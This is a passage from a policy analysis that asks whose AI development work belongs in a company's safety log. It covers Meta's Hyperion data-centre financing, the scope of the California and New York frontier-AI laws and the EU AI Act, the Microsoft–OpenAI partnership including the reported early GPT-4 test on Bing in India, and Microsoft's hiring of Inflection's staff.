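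Marks (2026), in *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?*, adds that these deals spread the cost among investors who chose to take the risk, and that they pay for land, buildings and equipment that will still exist if AI disappoints. He cites a property-market report of a record-low 1.4% vacancy rate in North American data centres. These physical assets distinguish the deals from the Raptors, which relied heavily on Enron's own shares.

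Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders bear some of the risk. They could lose some of the money they invested if Meta could not pay or if the campus did badly after the guarantee ended. But Meta has agreed to cover much of the loss they would otherwise face if it left early. Moody's points out that Meta may not have to update investors on what it expects to pay under the guarantee until a payment becomes probable, which could be many years away.

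Marks also recalls a client from the 1980s, the biotechnology company Centocor. It held minority stakes in partnerships that raised money to develop drugs, and it had the exclusive right to use the results. Marks uses the example to show that off-balance-sheet financing can be harmless, but Centocor's arrangement is also closer to the problem with safety logs than Hyperion is, because the partnerships paid for the research itself, while the Hyperion venture provides a place to do it.

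### Who owns the building and who trains the model

The accounting for Hyperion depends on who controls the venture that owns the campus, but setting the reporting boundary of a safety log requires knowing who trains, tests and runs models there. Meta could be right that it doesn't control the venture and still be responsible for all the AI work on the site.

Suppose Meta keeps a log covering only the data centres it owns. In 2030 it trains a model using 2 × 10^26 computing operations, of which 1.2 × 10^26 take place at Hyperion and the rest at its own sites. The log would record only 0.8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use to define a frontier developer, although the full run is twice that threshold. If Meta then tested the model at Hyperion and its staff used it there, the log would omit that too, and a hash chain would not reveal the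 omissions.

A log of all the training, testing and internal use that Meta directs would include the whole run, whoever owned the building. This example is hypothetical. Meta's leases do not begin until 2029, and no one has shown that Meta has left work at Hyperion out of any safety record or planned to.

Basing the log on who owns the computers would be an improvement, since Meta will probably install its own at Hyperion. But Meta has also committed to buying cloud capacity from other companies, which may own both the building and the computers. The log would then miss the work Meta runs there.

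Attributing computing to the company that backs it financially can produce the opposite mistake, because another company may be using it. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.72bn of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to other customers. If another developer buys some of it, Meta will have backed capacity on which it trains nothing. The same could happen at Hyperion. Meta might leave in 2033, pay billions of dollars under the guarantee and keep its 20% stake while a competitor trained models in the buildings, and those training runs would belong in the competitor's log.

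Copying the boundary from Meta's consolidated accounts would not help either. If EY had insisted on consolidation, the campus would have moved onto Meta's balance sheet without any change in who used it. What a safety log covers should not depend on how important accountants think it is to find future tenants.

Even with the right boundary, an auditor would need a way to check what happened on the site. The public lease terms identify Meta as the user, so an auditor would at least know to ask for Hyperion's records. The landlord may not be much help, because Meta manages the property for it. Electricity bills could show that the computers were busy, but not whether they were training a new model or answering questions from Facebook users.

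## AI laws and company frameworks: whose development work counts

Neither California nor New York requires a running log of AI development, but each state's law defines which developers and models it covers, and the two sets of definitions are almost identical. The New York wording comes from the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of a bill amending the RAISE Act. MLex reported in March 2026 that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the Senate version (*New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*).

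### Affiliates count towards revenue

Both laws define an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another. Each law uses the term only to decide whether a frontier developer is "large", not to set the boundary of what it must report. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year.

Only frontier developers that count as large under the size test need a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They are also the only ones that can be fined for missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements.

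If a company with $2bn of revenue trains a frontier model in a new subsidiary with no revenue, the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer because its parent's revenue counts. The group therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by moving its training into such a subsidiary.

However, the definition does not extend those duties to the parent. They apply to a frontier developer and mostly concern "its" models, so a parent that has trained nothing itself does not have to publish a framework. If a second subsidiary tests the model for its own purposes, neither law clearly requires anyone to report the results, because the developer has to summarise only the assessments carried out under its own framework.

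Neither law defines control or sets an ownership percentage for it, though some export-control rules have set one. An independent contractor or cloud provider is unlikely to be an affiliate, however much of the work it does. FIN 46R counted some close business partners as a company's "de facto agents", but the affiliate definition has no equivalent provision.

### Who has trained a frontier model

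California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold. New York uses the same wording.

"Initiated" most naturally means "started". On that reading, a company is covered once it begins a training run that it expects to pass the threshold. The words "intends to use" support this reading. But "initiated" could also include paying someone else to do the training.

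The second condition depends on who uses the computers, so their ownership should not matter. In the hypothetical example of Meta training a model partly at Hyperion, Meta would have used all 2 × 10^26 operations even though a joint venture owned one of the sites. The same should be true of a developer that trains a model on rented cloud computers.

Commissioned training is harder to classify. If a company hires a contractor to train a model on the contractor's own machines, the company may have initiated the training, but it is less clear that the company has used the computing power. The contractor has used it, so the contractor is probably a frontier developer, but it would be a large frontier developer only if its own group earned more than $500m. A small contractor working for a very rich client might therefore have only the lighter duties, and the client might have none.

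### A model trained in two stages

Suppose company A trains a model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations. Its affiliate B then trains the same model with another 0.5 × 10^26. The total is 1.2 × 10^26.

The result appears to be a frontier model under both laws, which count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It is less certain whether anyone is its frontier developer, because neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations.

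It is sensible to look at the computing power each person used, because without that condition a start-up that downloaded a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and made a small adjustment could count as a frontier developer. But the same condition may exclude both A and B.

In California, the argument for adding affiliates' computing together relies on a clause requiring courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes. One purpose is to give the public reliable information about the most advanced models, and two affiliates could avoid providing it by dividing a training run if their computing were counted separately. But the legislature expressly added affiliates' revenue together and did not do the same for computing, and a court could reasonably conclude that this was deliberate. SB 53 also does not define "person".

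New York defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B planned the two stages together, they could count as one person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This wording is broader than the affiliate definition because it could also cover two unrelated companies working on a joint project. But the law does not define "acting in concert", and common ownership may not be enough if B acted on its own. The law also does not specify which member of a group would have to publish the documents.

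The most likely answers depend on how the two companies worked together.

| Facts | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A directs both stages and pays for B's machines | A probably qualifies, if directing B's machines counts as using them | A probably qualifies, or A and B do as a group |
| A and B plan the model together, and each runs its own stage | Unclear | A and B probably qualify as a group |
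| B decides independently to continue training A's model | Probably neither | Probably neither |

If nobody qualifies, nobody has to publish a report on the model or report an incident, even if the model passes the threshold. Similarly, FIN 46R could leave a variable interest entity (VIE) out of everyone's accounts.

Splitting a training run would help a newcomer more than an established developer. A company that has already trained one frontier model by itself is a frontier developer, and it must publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The wording does not limit this requirement to models for which the company supplied all the computing.

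### Early access for partners and testers

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but both laws exclude access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

Some exclusion of this kind is necessary. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, so those evaluators need access to the model before the report is written. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to publish the report before giving them that access.

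The exclusion also means that a partner could spend months helping to develop a model before the public learns anything about it. The developer would still have to report a critical safety incident involving the model during that time. A large developer that has assessed the risks of its internal use of a model must also cover that use in its summaries to the state, but it is unclear whether the partner's work counts as the developer's internal use. Neither law defines "internal use" or "third party".

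Corporate groups create the same difficulty. If a subsidiary trains a model and its parent's engineers use it to write software, the parent could be a third party because it is a separate company. The subsidiary would then have deployed the model and would need to publish a report. If the parent is not a third party, the work looks more like internal use, and the state would receive only summaries of any risk assessments. A partner may also use a model for more than evaluation. Microsoft, for example, has put OpenAI's models into its own products.

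### New York's ownership filing

New York will also require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must list the names the developer does business under, its addresses, its contacts and its main owners. California has no equivalent requirement.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or other information in the statement changes materially. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or correct false information in it.

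These lists cover the developer's owners but not the entities that the developer owns. Suppose an investor holds 6% of a private AI company, and that company owns all of an overseas subsidiary that runs half of its capability tests. The filing must name the investor, but the ownership rules do not require it to name the subsidiary. The lists also leave out joint ventures and contractors. An official could learn from the filing who profits from a developer, but little about where its work takes place.

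New York could fix this without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and the office can add reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could ask every large developer to list the subsidiaries, partners and contractors that train, test or run its frontier models. Enron's directors received incomplete lists of the LJM deals, so the office would also need a way to check these lists against outside records.

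The law separately exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI. A company working with one would keep its own duties, but the university would have none for its part of the research.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

An earlier California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dealt with outside entities much more directly. It passed both houses of the California Legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

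SB 1047 would have told courts to disregard corporate formalities, meaning the legal separation between companies in a group, and hold affiliated entities jointly liable if two things were true:

- The entities had designed their corporate structure to limit or avoid liability "purposely and unreasonably".
- As a result, the structure would have made it hard to recover penalties or damages, or to obtain an injunction.

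This rule covered who pays after a violation, and it would not have put a subsidiary's work into the developer's records. It also required proof of what the companies had intended. A test based on purpose might have failed for Chewco, because investigators with access to Enron's files could not establish why the deal went ahead in the form it did. Enron still had to consolidate Chewco because the accounting test did not depend on motive.

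The bill's provisions on contractors were more practical. A developer would have had to make senior staff responsible for making sure employees and contractors followed its safety protocol. An outside auditor would have examined those controls every year. Contractors' employees could have used the developer's anonymous reporting channel, and the bill would have barred contractors from punishing employees who reported certain dangers or violations to the state.

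SB 53 kept an anonymous reporting channel and protection against retaliation, but only for a frontier developer's employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections while amending the bill, according to the California State Assembly (2025). An engineer at an outside testing company may be the first to notice that a result never reached the developer's log, but SB 53 would probably not protect that engineer, though other California employment laws might.

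SB 1047 would also have created outside records of large training runs. Cloud companies and other operators of large computing clusters would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. They would have had to:

- identify the customer, its business purpose and its source of payment
- assess whether it planned to train a covered model
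- keep the internet addresses it used and the time of each access
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training or models quickly.

The rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Actual training is slower, so it would take several weeks.

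These records could have exposed an unlogged run, because the provider would have kept them separately from the developer. But they would have covered only customers, so a developer using its own cluster would have produced none. A run divided between two providers might also not have looked large enough to either. SB 53 contains none of these checks.

SB 53 also left out the part of SB 1047 that came closest to requiring a safety log. SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer would also have had to record the tests and their results in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep those records for five years after the model was withdrawn. This duty would have covered only tests used in the assessment, so a developer might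 still have left out a partner's unfavourable test that it had not used.

SB 1047 would probably have treated the two-stage model the same way as the New York law. It defined "person" in the same words, including groups acting in concert. B's work would have passed the bill's separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to models that were already covered, and A's model, at 0.7 × 10^26 operations, would not have been covered.

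### Having a model developed: the EU's provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company therefore can't avoid being the provider by paying somebody else to train the model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of who counts as a model's provider. If A has B develop a model on its behalf and then places it on the market, A is the provider. If a consortium has a model developed for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission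 has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission's view of later work is more useful for deciding what a log should cover. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large initial training run and to include any further development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider", before or after release. For the most capable models, providers must assess and reduce serious risks throughout that lifecycle. They must also keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested each model they place on the market, including the evaluation results, and supply it to regulators on request.

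This is probably the closest thing in current law to a development record that includes contractors' work. But it describes a model and does not have to list every event in the model's development.

Someone who modifies a model independently can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original was classed as posing systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also classed as posing systemic risk. The EU presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the US states' threshold.

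In the two-stage example, A's model passes the EU threshold on its own. B uses about 71% as much computing as A did (0.5 ÷ 0.7). If B works for A, its work is part of A's lifecycle. If B works independently and places the result on the market, B becomes a provider. Either way, somebody is responsible for B's work, which neither state law guarantees.

The one-third test could still miss gradual changes. Suppose two unrelated companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the computing that went into the original. Neither reaches the one-third threshold, although together they have added 60%. The Commission calls the figure only "indicative", so it could treat one of them as a provider if the model had changed significantly. FASB's 10% equity presumption also left room for judgement.

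The EU also counts computing differently, generally requiring providers to include all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, even if it was used for someone else's earlier model. If a company generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100. It can leave out exploratory research, safety testing and the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one. These exclusions affect whether a model passes the threshold, but they would be a poor guide to what belongs in a safety log, because safety tests are some of the most important entries.

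It is unclear how the EU rules apply to models used only for a developer's own research, or to a parent company and its subsidiary. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that only used a model to speed up its own research might therefore fall outside the rules. The Commission's examples of providers don't include a parent company and its subsidiary.

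A recent EU amendment mentions corporate groups to settle which regulator is in charge, but it does not make one company in a group responsible for recording another's work. According to the European Parliament, the EU's AI Office has sole authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same provider developed both, or when the two providers belong to the same "undertaking". CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes this as the same corporate group and dates the change to 27 July 2026.

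### What company frameworks have to cover

California and New York leave many details to each developer's safety framework. Both states' laws list ten subjects that the framework must address, including outside evaluation, security for unreleased models, internal governance and risks from internal use. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. Neither list requires a developer to identify the subsidiaries, partners or contractors whose work its framework covers.

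Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework because of SB 53, and describes it as covering cyber, weapons, sabotage and loss-of-control risks for "our frontier models". That clearly includes the models Anthropic trains and releases under its own name, but it is unclear from the phrase alone whether it includes a model that Anthropic paid another company to train, or a partner's tests of a Claude model. A developer could remove the doubt by committing in its framework to apply the same rules to work that others do under its direction.

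Such a sentence would have legal force, because both states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The threat of a fine might also discourage companies from making the promise, since a developer that promises to supervise its contractors and fails takes more legal risk than one that says nothing about them.

The ban on misleading statements gives regulators another way to deal with omissions. Suppose a large developer states that it tests every frontier model before staff use it, while engineers at its subsidiary are using one that nobody has tested. The statement could be misleading even if the developer's own log is accurate. But both laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which might protect a developer that honestly thought its framework didn't cover the subsidiary.

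### Models below the threshold

The 10^26-operation threshold may exclude more development work than corporate structure does. In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of its models from that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A model below the threshold could still be among the most capable.

If the states' way of counting gives similar totals, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under either law. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for such models or report incidents involving them, though California encourages companies to report the incidents. SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover serious dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

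As training becomes more efficient, a single subsidiary or contractor can more easily develop a highly capable model without reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations. Adding up the whole group's computing would not help if the total were still below the threshold. A safety log would need to include models based on what they can do, as well as on how much computing went into them.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider how easily companies can tell whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. These considerations could count against a rule based on who directs the work, since ownership is usually easier to check.

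Federal law could also narrow what the states can require. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each incident report.

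## Microsoft and OpenAI: a cloud partner with its own access to the models

California and New York leave it unclear whether a developer's reports should include a partner's work on a frontier model. Microsoft is probably the most prominent partner of this kind. It owns part of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. It also rents computers to OpenAI, builds products on its models and competes with it. The companies have announced the main terms of their partnership, and nobody has shown that either used it to keep work out of a safety record. But Microsoft can modify, test and release OpenAI's models on its own systems, and it reportedly once let the public use one before a joint safety board had reviewed it.

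### What Microsoft owns, supplies and may use

Microsoft has invested more than $13bn in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Microsoft's stake came to roughly 27%, which Microsoft (2025) valued at about $135bn. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250bn of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

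Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. This right covers the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and the code for running and fine-tuning them, so Microsoft can legally keep training an OpenAI model on its own machines. The October agreement gave Microsoft separate rights to OpenAI's research (the confidential methods behind the models), including models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. These research rights were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has defined as AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people.

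The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which The Decoder called a significant shift from earlier agreements. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the systems used for the leading models of the time. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft has since set up its own "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman.

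Microsoft (2026) announced a looser arrangement on 27 April 2026.

| Term | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, lasting to 2032 | Non-exclusive, lasting to 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Mostly Azure for access through other companies' software, any cloud for other products | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
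| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Quartz (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. Microsoft also kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. The April announcement does not mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has a claim on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Those models matter for a safety log because the public may never learn they exist.

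### What competition regulators found

Regulators have examined the partnership to find out whether it harms competition, but their findings also show how much a partner can learn and influence without owning a developer. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff found but does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented.

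Some of the rights resemble variable interests, the stakes that accountants use to work out who must consolidate an entity.

| Right | How widely FTC staff found it | Does it resemble a variable interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | All three partnerships | Yes, its value rises and falls with the developer's |
| A share of revenue | More than one | Probably, since payments depend on the developer's sales |
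| A commitment by the developer to buy cloud services | All three | Partly, since the partner loses business if the developer fails |
| Access to models and research | More than one | Only loosely, although it can be very valuable |
| Consultation or advance notice of important decisions | At least one | No, this gives influence, not exposure to gains and losses |
| Engineers working inside the other company | At least one | No, for the same reason |

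The cloud commitment gives the provider less of a stake in its partner than it appears to. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The rights at the bottom of the table matter most to a safety log. In one partnership, employees on exchange could spend most of their time at the other company and develop products jointly. One company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. If an engineer tested an OpenAI model in OpenAI's offices under an OpenAI manager, the test would belong in OpenAI's log even if Microsoft paid the engineer. Another cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. That training would belong in the cloud company's log, but the developer might want to know about it.

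FTC staff removed names to protect trade secrets, so most of these findings cannot be attributed to Microsoft. More is public about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. It had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". By contrast, Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

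Under UK merger law, a move from material influence over a company's policy to de facto control (control in practice) can count as a merger. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. The CMA therefore could not review the partnership as a merger, and it did not decide whether the partnership did harm.

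US accounting rules would probably lead to a similar answer, although the tests differ. Microsoft clearly has a lot to gain or lose from OpenAI, but under FAS 167 it would have to consolidate OpenAI only if it also directed the activities that matter most to OpenAI's results. As with Meta at Hyperion, however, Microsoft can direct all of its own work with an OpenAI model without controlling OpenAI.

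### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had been through the process.

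People in India were using the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine before its wider launch in February 2023. A user there reported its strange behaviour in November 2022 (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving oddly, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

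Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board approved it.

Microsoft has reportedly since abandoned the main part of that denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation and adds that Microsoft then confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The following month, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

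Microsoft itself said that it had tested a chatbot in India. The test probably included GPT-4, as Microsoft reportedly confirmed, but a secondhand news report is weaker evidence than a published company statement would be. If Microsoft changed the model during the test, its two earlier statements could both have been true of the original chatbot, but Shaw's denial covered the Indian tests as a whole.

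The claim that the board had not approved the test is plausible but harder to check. Kokotajlo and Campbell both make it, and so does the journalist Keach Hagey in a book summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, but all three accounts may come from the same few people at OpenAI. Which body should have given approval is also unclear, because Shaw spoke of a predecessor to the board while Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021. The rules in force in 2022 may not have clearly covered a limited test, although using an unreleased model in a public search engine sounds very much like downstream deployment.

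It is also unclear what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that its leadership did not learn of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. According to Hagey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the board about the unapproved test. One director, Tasha McCauley, reportedly heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch describes the deployment as one of the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss him in 2023.

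Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. With a reliable log of the safety board's decisions, the directors could have checked Altman's statement in minutes. They might still have learned nothing about India from the log, because nobody had asked the safety board for a decision to record.

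The episode is the closest reported case to work outside a developer's records, but nobody has documented that the test was concealed from a safety log. Nobody has published what either company recorded about the test. Microsoft may have kept careful records that OpenAI's directors never saw.

### Whose log should hold the entry

Suppose OpenAI gives Microsoft version A of a model. Microsoft fine-tunes it into version B, finds that B fails a safety test, and lets 10,000 people use B anyway. Microsoft directed the fine-tuning, the failed test and the release, so its log should contain full entries for all three.

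OpenAI's log should record when it supplied version A, for what uses, and what testing it had done. If Microsoft later reports the failed test, OpenAI should also log that report, since the weakness may already have been in A. If OpenAI asked Microsoft to run the test, both companies should log the test itself.

A company should log another company's test if it relies on the result, for example in deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI would then have to log a Microsoft test that it cited in its own safety case, even if it had not asked for the test. A rule based only on who benefits would be far too broad. Microsoft can benefit from almost everything OpenAI does because of its 27% stake, so it would have to log every OpenAI training run, including runs it knew nothing about.

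State law would not settle whether Microsoft's tests must be reported. The company's 27% stake probably does not make it an affiliate of OpenAI, and the law does not clearly require even an affiliate's tests to be reported.

Both companies could follow their own rules and still leave the work out of their safety records. OpenAI might treat the release of version B as a Microsoft product decision, while Microsoft might treat the safety of the underlying model as OpenAI's responsibility. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's log would see that the model had been tested but would find no record of the failed test.

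The best protection against this gap is for OpenAI to log the handover. An auditor who reads in the log that Microsoft received version A knows to ask what Microsoft did with it. The entry would be just as useful if Microsoft had done nothing, because the auditor could ask Microsoft to confirm that.

### When two logs disagree

If both companies log the same work, their entries may not match. For example, OpenAI's log might show the safety board approving a model for Bing on 12 December, while Microsoft's shows the model reaching users in one country on 3 November. Microsoft could have released the model without approval, or the December entry could refer to a later version or to a wider launch that needed a separate decision. An auditor could not determine which explanation is right from the dates alone.

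A fingerprint of the model's weights would help, but only if the companies recorded it carefully. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so version B has a different fingerprint from version A even when everyone has behaved properly. Microsoft's entry would therefore need two fingerprints:

- H(weights of A), which should match the one in OpenAI's handover entry
- H(weights of B), which identifies the model that Microsoft tested and released

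Two systems with identical weights can behave differently. Microsoft (2023) describes a "metaprompt" in Bing, background instructions that guide the chatbot's behaviour. If OpenAI tested a model with one set of instructions and Microsoft released it with another, OpenAI's results would not fully apply to Bing. Microsoft's log would also have to identify the metaprompt and any filters Microsoft had added.

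Matching entries create a smaller problem, double counting. If five tests fail and the two companies report them under different names, a regulator could count ten failures. Consolidated accounts avoid this by cancelling out transactions between companies in the same group. In their safety logs, the companies could give each event a shared reference number, so that an auditor would count it once but still see both descriptions. They should keep both descriptions rather than agree on one, because a disagreement may be the only sign that one record is wrong.

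Microsoft's records could also help show whether OpenAI's log is complete. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and services for other developers. While that arrangement lasted, Azure's usage records should have covered nearly every large OpenAI training run, and an auditor could have compared the computing OpenAI bought with the runs it logged. Microsoft was hardly neutral, though, since it had invested in OpenAI and had models of its own.

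That check has become harder as OpenAI has added suppliers. The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal in 2025 to run its services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50bn in OpenAI. This makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but an auditor now needs usage records from several companies to check the same total.

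### Why Microsoft would keep its own records

Microsoft has good reasons not to put everything into OpenAI's log. It offers many other companies' models on Azure, whose catalogue had nearly 1,700 models by May 2024. It has also promised its business customers security and privacy, and records of how they use a model could reveal their plans or personal data. Sharing details of a security flaw in Bing too widely could also help attackers.

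Microsoft also reviews its products for risks that have little to do with how OpenAI trained a model. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says that staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's safety, human rights or life opportunities. A hospital tool and a search engine might use the same model but need very different reviews, and the company that designed the product is usually better placed to do them.

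The strongest reason is competition. FTC staff were concerned that partnerships give cloud companies sensitive information about developers' models, methods and finances, which they could use to build rival products. One company's internal documents mentioned the risk of a partner "cloning" its research. If Microsoft could read all of OpenAI's safety log, it would learn about experiments and unreleased models that it might have no right to see. OpenAI would likewise learn about Microsoft's own models if it could read Microsoft's log.

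Those concerns justify separate logs, but they don't justify keeping an auditor from seeing both. Each company could show the relevant parts of its log to the same independent auditor without showing them to the other company. The auditor would start with the models that passed between the companies, match their fingerprints across the two logs, and ask about anything that appeared in only one.

For this to work, the partnership contract would have to give the auditor access to Microsoft's records of work on OpenAI models, including work Microsoft did without OpenAI. The access would have to continue after the partnership ended, since Microsoft could still hold copies of the models. The public summaries of the 2025 and 2026 agreements mention no such right.

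## Microsoft and Inflection: hired teams, licensed models and contractors

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a two-year-old AI company, and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, still decided that a business had changed hands. Such deals create a problem for safety logs because the team takes its knowledge to the new employer, while the old employer owns the records of the team's earlier training runs and tests. Contractors create a similar problem when they do development work for one company and keep the records at another.

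### What moved to Microsoft

Inflection's main product was Pi, a free chatbot that it launched in May 2023 as a friendly companion. Pi ran on Inflection's own models, the latest of which was Inflection 2.5. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out five parts of the deal:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and another co-founder, Karén Simonyan, became its chief scientist.
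- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- Microsoft also paid for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
- Some of the hired staff would give Inflection engineering support for a transition period.

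The CMA removed the prices from the published decision. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) cite a figure of about $650m in a letter to the US competition agencies.

Inflection kept Pi, its models and the rest of its intellectual property. It appointed a new chief executive and focused on selling AI to other businesses, partly through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had not wanted the whole company because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot.

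### Why the CMA decided that a business had changed hands

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. The law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it does not have to be a company.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets" that any employer might find on the open market. It said each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it had taken the licence only so that nobody could sue over its new staff using what they already knew. Inflection still owned its technology and could do what it liked with it.

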